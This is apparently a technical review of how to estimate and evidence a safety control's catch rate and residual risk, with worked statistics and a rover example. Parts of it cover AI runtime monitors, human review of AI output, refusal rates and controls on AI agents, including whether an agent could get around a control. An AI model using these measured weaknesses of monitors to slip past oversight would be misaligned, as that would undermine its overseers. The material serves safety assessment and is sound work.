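| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 0.1 | May fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Remote override by a human operator | 0.1 | The operator may be tired or slow to respond |
| A separate AI system that avoids collisions using laser sensing | 0.01 | Different sensors and algorithms make a shared failure less likely |
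| Hard-wired emergency stop that an operator must press | 0.1 | Does not depend on the AI software |

With these credits, the calculated frequency falls to once in a million years, against a target of once in 100,000. Chambers gives no failure data for the four values, which look like standard LOPA credits applied to new kinds of control. The separate AI system gets the same 0.01 as a relief valve, for which the industry has decades of records. Two of the protections depend on an operator. According to Bridges and colleagues, LOPA allows credit for any one work group only once per scenario, so only one of the two should be credited unless different teams are responsible for them. The calculated frequency would then only just meet the target, before any allowance for the shared training data. The worksheet is a useful list of questions to ask about an AI control, but its numbers are placeholders.

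### Expert judgement

No standard table covers a check for impossible rover movements, so a project has to ask people who know the sensor and the software. Often this happens in a meeting where someone suggests 99 percent, nobody objects, and the figure goes into the risk model. The first person to speak may have decided the answer, and nobody will know later how much the others disagreed.

Structured elicitation is a more careful way of collecting judgements. A facilitator first defines the quantity precisely enough that a later measurement could check the estimates. For the rover, the quantity could be how many of 1,000 large wrong values produced during indoor mapping would reach the position filter. Each expert privately gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. The group discusses the differences, the experts privately revise their answers, and the facilitator combines them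 using a rule chosen in advance.

The rule for combining estimates can greatly affect the result. Suppose three engineers give best estimates of 2, 10 and 60 misses in 1,000. The median is 10, which gives an integrity of 99 percent, but the average is 24, which gives 97.6 percent. Reporting either figure alone would hide that one engineer expects 30 times as many misses as another.

Experts also tend to be overconfident. A well-calibrated expert's 90 percent ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten, but calibration research has repeatedly found that people's ranges are too narrow and miss it much more often than they expect. Some elicitation methods, notably Roger Cooke's, therefore include test questions to which the facilitator knows the answers, and give more weight to experts who do well on them.

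People become better calibrated when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but a reliable control provides very little feedback. If a check's integrity is 99 percent, an engineer who watches it handle 30 bad readings has a 74 percent chance of seeing no misses. If its integrity is 97 percent, the chance is 40 percent. That much experience can show that a control is not terrible, but it is not enough to distinguish 99 percent integrity from 97 percent.

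Bridges and colleagues describe a similar problem in chemical plants. Some staff believe their equipment is more reliable than the textbook values, although the site may have only 20 years of history. They may also leave out failures that someone found and fixed before they caused harm, even though these still count as equipment failures. However, the same paper argues that an experienced team reviewing a plant's hazards often judges risk as well as LOPA does. These claims are compatible because deciding whether a scenario needs more protection is easier than estimating one control's reliability.

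### Early test data

A count from a test has an advantage over the other sources because it concerns the control itself. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW assessed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example with invented numbers, three sensors each face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively.

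The method adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters, so a sensor that missed nothing still gets a small miss probability. The estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which give integrities of 99.9, 99.8 and 99.7 percent. More trials justify more confidence in these estimates, but only for the conditions of the test.

The injected errors therefore need to be representative. Suppose a rover is in a room 10 metres long. If one tester adds 50 metres to the sensor's readings, the threshold check will catch every one. If another adds 3 metres, the check will catch only the readings that end up outside the room. Both testers could report a catch rate for "large wrong values", but the two rates would be hardly comparable.

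Supplier data raise the same concern. The fuel storage guidance recommends figures from the actual operation or a similar one. It warns that manufacturers may have obtained their figures in an idealised environment, so performance on site may be considerably worse.

Werling and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of failure. They use test counts to estimate how often a sensor overlooks something, but rely on development standards to deal with software bugs, because no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted. The rover's checks could fail for either reason. An early test might give a fair estimate of how often a plausible-looking error slips through, but miss a bug that appears only after a week of continuous running.

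### Why the figure is so often round

LOPA credits and SIL bands both go up in powers of ten, so estimates based on them are likely to be 90, 99 or 99.9 percent. People who estimate from experience also tend to choose familiar numbers, and 99 is the highest whole percentage below 100.

Rounding is reasonable when the evidence supports nothing finer. Bridges and colleagues recommend writing a typical miss probability as 10^(−2±1), meaning between 0.1 and 0.001, which corresponds to an integrity between 90 and 99.9 percent. Writing only "99 percent" suggests that the estimate is precise enough to distinguish 99 percent from 98, when it may not even rule out 90.

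### When a target becomes a finding

The most damaging mistake with a first estimate is to read a target as a finding, which can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a safety analysis requires a check to catch 99 percent of bad readings. An engineer enters a miss probability of 0.01 in the risk model until test results are available. Months later, a colleague writing the assurance case finds the 0.01 and reports that the check catches 99 percent. The calculated risk meets the target only because the 0.01 came from the target.

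Pai's example shows how convincing this circular reasoning can look. Putting the required 10 percent miss probability per image back into the formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000, well within the limit. Pai says that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", which is correct, but it would be true even if nobody had trained the network yet. The paper states clearly that its method specifies requirements and does not verify them, but a reader who sees only the final numbers could easily miss that.

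HSE requires companies to demonstrate that a safety system has achieved its required integrity in design, installation, operation and maintenance. A company that has a supplier's SIL certificate for one component must still confirm the integrity of the whole function. Bridges and colleagues argue that the usual SIL calculation covers only the instruments and leaves out human errors, such as forgetting to switch a bypassed system back on or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They say that including these errors can lower a function's rating from SIL 3 to SIL 1, which means at least ten times as many misses.

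A recent proposal for AI agents shows how easily a number can enter a risk formula before there is evidence for it. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, calculates a risk score for an agent that acts on uncertain beliefs, then adjusts it for human approval, monitoring and other controls:

residual risk = (1 − κ) × the agent's risk before controls

The parameter κ (kappa) is the overall effectiveness of the controls, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Dixon illustrates it with an invented example in which human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so κ is 0.8. Dixon also presents a real case study, in which a language model judges the state of the stock market, but reports only the risk before controls and does not estimate κ.

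Dixon calls this part of the work preliminary and proposes estimating κ as one minus the ratio of incidents after the control to incidents before it. This formula doesn't account for changes in how many actions the agent takes. If an agent took 10,000 actions in the year before the control and 2,000 in the year after, a fall from 100 incidents to 20 would leave the incident rate at 1 percent, but the formula would give κ = 0.8 for a control that had done nothing. The formula also counts every incident equally, so a control that stopped many small errors and none of the disastrous ones would score well.

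Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, takes the opposite approach. R-BED is a proposed method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system, and one of its rules allows credit for a control only if there is evidence that it works. The method distinguishes four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the organisation has established |
|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists. |
| L1, designed | Someone has reviewed its design, including whether the AI model could get around it. |
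| L2, observed | Its measured effectiveness meets thresholds set before the test. |
| L3, verified | An independent party has verified that evidence. |

A control that protects against a severe or irreversible harm must reach at least L2 to earn credit. In Srivastava's invented example, a customer-service agent can issue refunds, and a separate server should block any refund over a set limit. The organisation decides in advance to accept a miss probability of up to 10 percent for a small pilot. The server blocks all 25 forbidden refunds in the first test, but 25 attempts are too few to rule out a miss probability above 10 percent with the required confidence, so the claim remains unresolved. After the organisation adds an independent authorisation check, a separate team makes 60 attempts and none gets through, which is enough to rule that out.

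The rule would stop anyone from entering a κ of 0.8 just because it seemed reasonable. It does not ensure that the test was good, and Srivastava acknowledges that a record could satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system. Nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. It also cannot replace first estimates, because designers have to choose between controls before they can test them. For the rover, the rule would let the team use 99 percent for planning, but the team could not lower its residual risk estimate on the basis of the two position checks until someone had measured how many bad readings they miss.

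## How much evidence does a 99 percent claim need?

A control has to stop 299 failures in a row before a team can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its integrity is at least 99 percent. This figure assumes that the tests resemble the demands the control will face in use, and meeting that assumption is usually harder than running the tests.

### Counting tests

Suppose the rover's movement check has an integrity of exactly 99 percent. It stops one bad reading with probability 0.99, two in a row with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and *n* in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. A worse check is less likely to manage the same run, so a long run without a miss is evidence against any integrity below 99 percent. For 95 percent confidence, the run must be long enough that such a check would complete it no more than 5 percent of the time:

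0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

The team rounds up to 299. Dividing 3 by the miss probability gives a close approximation, here 300. The exact number for a 99.9 percent claim is 2,995, so each extra nine requires about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent adds far fewer, bringing the total for a 99 percent claim to 459. At 95 percent confidence, a 90 percent claim requires only 29 tests, so the first 25 attempts on the refund server in Srivastava's example would have been four too few.

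A control that misses once can still support the claim if the team runs more tests. The calculation then adds the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none:

0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 473. Allowing two misses adds a third term and raises the number to 628.

| Misses allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a 99.5% control passes | Chance that a 99.9% control passes |
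|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The last two columns show the drawback of the shortest test. A control with 99.5 percent integrity is good enough but will probably fail all three versions. A team that expects its control to be only slightly better than 99 percent needs a much longer test, or it will often reject a control that meets the requirement.

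The team also has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 299 tests but extends the run to 473 whenever it sees one miss, a control at exactly 99 percent has a 7.6 percent overall chance of passing, which is above the 5 percent limit.

In the early laboratory test described in the previous section, the check stopped 198 of 200 bad readings. From that result, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the check's integrity is at least 96.9 percent. The check could be letting through three times as many bad readings as the 99 percent figure implies.

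After a miss, engineers may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. It is more conservative to keep the miss in the count and assume that the fix has not changed the software's reliability. A fix can fail or introduce a new fault, and the miss suggests that the software may contain other faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) discusses an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright on this point.

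### Stating an estimate with its weight

Two teams can both estimate 99 percent when one has ten times as much evidence as the other. A beta distribution records the estimate and the amount of evidence together. It assigns a probability to every range of possible integrities, using two numbers, *a* and *b*. The density at integrity *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1), and the mean is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Beta(99, 1) and Beta(990, 10) therefore have the same mean but very different spreads:

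| | Beta(99, 1) | Beta(990, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean integrity | 99% | 99% |
| Standard deviation | 0.99 percentage points | 0.31 percentage points |
| Middle 90 percent of the distribution | 97.0% to 99.9% | 98.4% to 99.5% |
| Probability that integrity is below 98% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Probability that integrity is at least 99% | 63% | 54% |

Each catch in testing raises *a* by one, and each miss raises *b* by one. One more miss would lower the mean of the first distribution from 99 to 98 percent, but the mean of the second only from 99 to 98.9 percent.

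A team with no opinion might start from Beta(1, 1), which treats every integrity from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This becomes Beta(99, 1) after 98 catches and no misses, or Beta(990, 10) after 989 catches and nine misses. BMW's rule of adding one to the misses and two to the encounters gives the average miss probability from the same starting point.

In the last row of the table, the team with less evidence has the higher probability of meeting the 99 percent requirement. This is because its distribution, Beta(99, 1), peaks at 100 percent and has a long tail of much worse values that pulls the mean down to 99. Neither distribution comes near 95 percent confidence in the claim. Starting from Beta(1, 1), a team would reach that confidence after 299 catches in a row, which give Beta(300, 1) with a mean of about 99.7 percent. So a team with enough evidence for a 99 percent claim will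 usually have a mean estimate noticeably above 99.

An engineer can also choose *a* and *b* from judgement, before any tests. This is a reasonable way to record a first estimate if the engineer recognises how strongly the chosen values affect the result. Writing Beta(99, 1) for an untested rover check, for example, would give the engineer's opinion roughly as much influence as 98 successful tests.

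### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

The choice of starting distribution, called the prior, can determine the result when there are few tests. Most engineers could defend one or two statements about a control, but not a full distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of someone who is 90 percent confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001, but cannot say how far below or above it might be.

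In this situation, the analyst can use conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst considers every prior that agrees with the engineer's statements, updates each one with the test results, and reports the least favourable answer. In practice, the analyst can derive the worst prior directly, and it usually consists of a few isolated points.

For example, suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that the movement check has a miss probability of 1 percent or less. Before any tests, the worst prior assigns 90 percent probability to a miss probability of 1 percent and 10 percent to a check that misses everything. The average miss probability is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.9 percent. After 299 tests without a miss, a check that misses everything is no longer credible, so the worst prior now puts the 10 percent at a miss probability of about 1.3 percent, and the average falls to just over 1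 percent. A Beta(1, 1) prior would give an average of 0.33 percent after the same tests. More testing cannot bring the worst case below 1 percent, because the engineer gave no probability that the check is better than that.

A single miss drastically changes the result in this example. The engineer's 90 percent could all refer to a perfect check, and one miss proves that the check is not perfect. That leaves only the other 10 percent, about which the engineer said nothing, so the worst case is a check that stops almost nothing, even after a million catches. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that such a result is too conservative, because it shows which unfavourable possibilities the stated beliefs do not exclude. To improve on that result, the engineer needs evidence for a third statement, such as a probability that the check is very good but imperfect.

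Their figures show how much the prior can matter. In one case, the aim is a 99 percent probability that software will handle its next 46 demands without failing. The table gives the total number of demands needed, including any that fail. The conservative version keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability.

| Failures seen | Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | Conservative version |
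|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Those who find the conservative numbers impractical have a fair point, and Salako and Muhammad accept that very high reliability claims will need strong prior beliefs as well as tests. The argument for the method is that the team must write those beliefs down, so others can challenge them.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that no single prior is worst for every purpose, and that using the wrong one leads to unjustified optimism. In the movement check, if the team wants the probability that the integrity is at least 99 percent, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10 percent just below 99 percent, so close that no amount of testing can distinguish it from 99 percent. After 299 perfect tests, the worst-case average has improved tenfold,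 but the worst-case confidence in the claim is still 90 percent.

### What counts as a test

All these calculations assume that every test is a real demand, that the tests are independent, and that the mix of failures in the tests matches the mix in use.

Good readings do not count towards the 299, although the team needs them to measure false alarms. An artificial error also has to reach the control in the same form as a real one, so engineers should insert it before the rover's firmware averages the readings.

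Tests that repeat each other are not independent. Suppose a team makes 30 recordings of radio interference and takes ten bad readings from each. If the check handles all ten readings from a recording in the same way, the 300 readings count as only 30 independent tests. Thirty successes support a claim of only 90.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Real cases are seldom that extreme, but Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results.

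The mix is often the hardest condition to meet. Imagine a control that stops 99.9 percent of easy failures and 90 percent of hard ones. In 1,100 demands, of which 1,000 are easy and 100 are hard, it will miss about one easy failure and ten hard ones. That makes 11 misses in 1,100, or an integrity of exactly 99 percent. The same control has a different integrity wherever the mix is different:

| Share of failures that are hard | Overall integrity | Misses in 1,000 demands |
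|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 2 |
| 1 in 11 | 99.0% | 10 |
| 1 in 4 | 97.4% | 26 |
| 1 in 2 | 95.0% | about 50 |

In a small room, many of a rover's wrong positions will lie outside the walls. In a large hall, more of them will fall inside and look plausible, so they will be harder to detect overall, even with the same sensor and software. A test in the small room could justify a 99 percent claim there, but the same claim could be badly wrong for the hall.

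Reliability engineers call the expected pattern of use the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include it in their estimates because software reliability depends on how people use the software. They also separate testing that assesses reliability from testing that looks for bugs. Testing for bugs concentrates on inputs likely to cause failures, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise advises that test data should represent the items of concern, even if the mix then differs from that in the training data.

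A team that does not know the mix can test each class separately and report two figures. Claiming 99 percent for each of two classes takes 299 failure-free tests per class, or 598 in total, and the claim holds for any mix of the two. The team could not make that claim for the control in the table, because the control would almost certainly miss some of the 299 hard cases.

For a few controls, engineers can avoid sampling. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. They divided the possible inputs into a finite grid and compared the network's answer with the correct one at every point. The networks matched at least 97 percent of the data in the best configurations, and a lookup table supplied the right answer for the rest. The combined system is correct at every grid point, so engineers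 don't need to estimate its error rate there. This worked because a complete table of correct answers already existed. A similar approach might work for the rover's threshold check because the check is simple.

### Why false alarms belong beside the catch rate

A control that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100 percent. If the rover's movement check rejected every reading, it would catch every error, but the rover could not track its position. A control that rejected 99 percent of readings at random would have a catch rate of 99 percent without being able to recognise an error.

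Most checks have a threshold that trades one kind of error for the other. If the rover's check allows a movement of exactly 1 metre per second, ordinary noise will make it reject good readings from a rover at top speed. If it allows 5 metres per second, it will accept a false jump of 4 metres. For monitors on language models, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the two risks separately, as the probability of flagging a safe output and the probability of failing to flag an unsafe one. Setting a monitor to flag more readily raises the first risk and lowers the second.

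The trade-off was severe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which tested three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its intended approach path, one looked for images unlike the training data, and one examined the network's internal signals. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the network was wrong on about 20 percent of the images.

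| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results wrongly rejected | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 41% |

The percentages are calculated from the proportions that Dario and colleagues report. The last column serves as a baseline, because a monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as it rejected of images. Together, the three monitors caught 48 percent of errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 percent. Only the monitor of internal signals did clearly better than chance. The other two, however, are meant to detect conditions in which the network might fail, whether or not it does.

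When the researchers moderately blurred the images, the monitor for unusual images caught every error because it rejected every image. If a report gave only the catch rate, this result would look perfect.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change between setup and use. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors for robots controlled by AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, set to give false alarms 5 percent of the time on validation data, gave them 26.5 percent of the time in testing, averaged across three training runs.

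When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one sensor reading in 10,000 is bad, a check that catches 99 percent of bad readings and wrongly rejects 1 percent of good ones will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. Radiology departments have a milder version of this problem. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a checker that researchers tested first on reports with 127 planted errors, then on 800 consecutive real reports. Errors were more common in the planted sets than they are in real reports. On the real reports, 56.5 percent of the checker's alerts were correct.

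### What measured controls achieve

Recent measurements of AI monitors and of people checking AI output mostly fall below 99 percent, often far below. They make 99 percent look ambitious for a control that has to recognise a plausible-looking error. They do not show that NASA's figure was wrong, because comparing a position with a threshold is an easier task.

#### Monitors on perception and navigation

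Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, monitored a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90 percent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of them, or 93.5 percent.

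Because the monitor had only 31 failures to catch, the researchers can be 95 percent confident only that its integrity is at least 81 percent. Both misses occurred because the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. The catch rate could be much lower in a place where this mistake was common. The monitor gave no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, so Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate is probably no higher than 3.6 percent.

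An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response in time. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested this for a navigation monitor by rerunning 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm. Braking prevented 82 of them, or 96.5 percent, with a range of 90.1 to 98.8. The result leaves out any collision the monitor failed to predict. *Dual Stress* had also not yet compared it with braking at moments when no alarm had sounded, which might have prevented some of the same collisions.

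The timing results in *RESCUE* were less encouraging. If the robot carried on as before, each monitor raised its alarm after the last moment for recovery in more than half of the episodes where the researchers could determine both times. That moment often came early, so even a well-designed monitor would have had little time to raise the alarm. An integrity estimate should still count a late alarm as a miss, because the control did not reduce the risk.

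#### People checking AI output

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, and several studies have measured how often that works. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects figures on missing information. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* covers a test with planted errors in 200 radiology reports.

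| Who checked | What they checked | Errors caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in Kenya | 115 harmful AI recommendations in real consultations | 42% kept out of the final record | Sebin and Karaman Sebin |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion | 46% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Inexperienced radiologists | The same | 20% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
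| Clinicians with the source document | Missing information | 50% | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words that a reader could notice from the report alone | 62% on average, from 42% to 92% | *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* |
| Senior radiologists | Reports with planted errors | 89% | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* |
| Other radiologists | The same | 80% | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* |

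The mammogram experiment shows how much an AI system's wrong suggestions can reduce the accuracy of the person checking them. The 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which encouraged them to trust the system, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The experiment used a pretend AI product with a high error rate, so the exact figures may not apply to a hospital. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of its output did not significantly reduce the loss.

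One recent trial had a better result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings by pathologists with AI assistance. The AI system was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. That suggests the pathologists avoided such harm about nine times in ten when the AI was wrong, although some of the other 108 readings may have been wrong in ways the definition doesn't cover.

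An error that the checker misses does not always injure a patient. After the Kenyan study, a trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the AI system. The 42 percent is the catch rate of one control, and harm also depends on what happens afterwards.

#### Automated checks on AI output

Software that checks AI-written text has had mixed results. Noticing that a sentence is missing is harder than checking one that is there. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best automated judges caught between 25 and 37 percent of omissions from clinical notes.

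*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared two automated checkers with physicians on 100 draft messages to patients. The physicians found errors in 57 messages, the basic checker in 43 and the enhanced one in 36. If the physicians also found errors in every message the checkers flagged, the basic checker caught 75 percent of the 57 and the enhanced one 63 percent. Those are upper limits, and the real shares were probably lower because the checkers flagged communication and readability problems far more often than the physicians did.

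A language model's refusals also act as a content filter. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal rates for four kinds of harmful request to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, ranging from 81 percent for violence and extremism to 98 percent for self-harm. The paper proposes multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. With the paper's inputs, an unrefused self-harm request would occur about once in 90,000 queries and an unrefused sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual requests, but its inputs multiply to this one.) The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to recognise as the benchmark's.

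Results from such tests rarely come with an estimate of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. A filter that blocked 99 of 100 test prompts would score 99 percent, although the result supports only about 95 percent integrity at 95 percent confidence.

The count of errors can itself be unreliable. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the record. They used AI models to decide which suspected errors were genuine. Changing only the instruction to the reviewing model moved the share it confirmed from 9.3 to 79 percent. Two teams with different reviewers could therefore measure the same control and report very different integrities.

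## How do the figure and its uncertainty become a residual risk?

With one cause and one control, the calculation is a single multiplication:

residual frequency = frequency of the cause × miss probability

If a sensor produces 50 wrong values in 1,000 hours and a check stops 99 percent of them, an average of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 wrong values get past the check in that time. Halving the number of wrong values the sensor produces lowers this residual frequency as much as halving the share the check misses. If a team has tested its check thoroughly but guessed how often the sensor fails, its estimate of the residual frequency is therefore still a guess.

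### From one control to a bow-tie

A bow-tie needs two more rules, one for barriers that follow each other on a path and one for paths that meet. Denney, Pai and Johnson, in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, set out the rules behind AdvoCATE, NASA's software for building assurance cases. Along a path, the analyst multiplies the probability of the threat by the miss probability of each barrier:

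P(path) = P(threat) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

In an example of a drone's midair collision, ground-based surveillance and avoidance manoeuvres each have an integrity of 99 percent, an independent flight-abort system 99.9 percent, the pilot's actions 90 percent and emergency procedures 50 percent. Multiplying the five barriers' probabilities of failure gives 5 in a billion. But the integrities are estimated only to the nearest order of magnitude. If four of the probabilities were each three times the estimate, the true product would be 81 times the calculated one. The multiplication is also valid only if the barriers fail independently.

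Where two paths lead to the same event, the analyst uses the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two independent paths A and B, it gives:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The last term removes the double counting of cases in which both paths occur. With probabilities of 1 and 2 percent, the result is 2.98 percent. For rare events, the plain sum is only slightly too high, which is the safer error. Applying the recovery barriers to the probability of the top event in the same way gives the probability of the consequence.

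Denney also assumes that a threat with no barrier in its way always causes the top event. This is cautious, since some threats cause no such event by luck. The method also keeps the severity of the worst consequence fixed, so a control that makes an accident less severe but no less likely does not lower the calculated residual risk.

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the risk of a self-driving car or an underwater vehicle while it is moving. It uses frequencies instead of probabilities, which suits threats that occur many times. It multiplies each threat's frequency by the probabilities that the barriers miss it, then adds the results for all paths leading to the top event. Each barrier's integrity depends on current conditions. In the car example, automatic emergency braking becomes less reliable as rain increases and does not work if the radar fails.

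When conditions vary, the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose a car spends half its time in dry weather and half in heavy rain:

| | Dry | Rain | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches an obstacle too fast, per 1,000 hours | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Miss probability of emergency braking | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Collisions per 1,000 hours | 0.01 | 1.71 | 0.86 |

Multiplying the two averages, 5 and 10 percent, gives only 0.5 collisions per 1,000 hours. The true figure is 0.86, because the brakes work worst in the conditions where they are needed most. Hartsell and colleagues' printed formula for the final consequence also multiplies the averages. This makes no difference when the car's monitors have identified the current conditions, but it could understate the risk in an estimate made at design time.

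### The rover's residual risk

Sljivo and colleagues do not publish the frequencies behind their bow-tie, so the inputs here are invented. Each kind of large wrong value occurs 50 times per 1,000 hours, and each has its own control with an integrity of 99 percent.

| Kind of wrong value | Occurrences per 1,000 hours | Control | Integrity | Values that reach the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | 50 | Threshold check | 99% | 0.5 |
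| Plausible but impossible | 50 | Movement check | 99% | 0.5 |
| Both kinds | 100 | | | 1.0 |

One wrong value per 1,000 hours reaches the Kalman filter. If the movement check catches only 90 percent of the harder kind, 5 of those get through, and the total rises from 1 to 5.5. Even a perfect threshold check would then reduce the total only to 5.

Multiplying the two miss probabilities would be a serious mistake, because the controls guard against different failures and only the movement check can stop a plausible wrong value. The product, 0.01 × 0.01, is one miss in 10,000, which would give a residual frequency of one value per 100,000 hours. That is 100 times too low. The movement check might also catch some out-of-range values that the threshold check misses, since a sudden jump to 53 metres is also an impossible movement. A team would need evidence of this before taking credit for it.

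Within the movement check, multiplication applies to success rates rather than failure rates, because the control must both flag a wrong value and leave it out of the average. If each step works 99 percent of the time, the whole control works about 98 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and about twice as many wrong values get through as if only one step could fail.

A wrong value in the filter does not always cause a collision. Denney and colleagues treat a barrier that has its own weaknesses as the top event of a second, smaller bow-tie, and use the result as the barrier's miss probability in the main one. For the rover, that means estimating how often a wrong value makes the filter fail, and then how often a wrong position leads to a collision. If those shares were one in five and one in ten, this cause would produce 0.02 collisions per 1,000 hours, or one in 50,000 hours. Both shares are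 also invented. They scale the collision rate but do not affect the comparisons that follow, which count the wrong values reaching the filter.

### Replacing the single figure with a distribution

The calculation so far treats 99 percent as exact. That figure can be replaced with either of the previous section's beta distributions, Beta(99, 1) or Beta(990, 10), the second of which is based on more evidence. Suppose that the same uncertain integrity applies to both rover checks, and that the project tolerates two wrong values per 1,000 hours.

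| Long-run frequency of wrong values reaching the filter, per 1,000 hours | Exactly 99% | Beta(99, 1) | Beta(990, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95 percent upper bound | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that it exceeds 2 | 0 | 13.5% | 0.5% |

For Beta(99, 1), the chance that the miss probability exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)^99. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a miss probability of 2.98 percent, so the upper bound on the risk is about three times the figure calculated with exactly 99 percent. Setting *x* to 0.02 gives the 13.5 percent chance of exceeding the tolerance.

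The result also depends on whether the two checks share their uncertainty. If the same engineer judged both, any overoptimism would probably affect both estimates, so a single shared value is reasonable. If the team tested the checks separately and gave each its own Beta(99, 1), a low value for one would often coincide with a high value for the other. The mean would still be 1.0, but the upper bound would fall to 2.4 and the chance of exceeding the tolerance would fall to about 9 percent.

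A distribution can be too narrow. Beta(99, 1) gives a chance of only about 3 in 100,000 that a check catches less than 90 percent, so a team that considers 90 percent a realistic possibility for the movement check should not use that distribution. The process industry's rule of thumb is that a typical miss probability could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. That would put the rover's residual frequency anywhere between 0.1 and 10.

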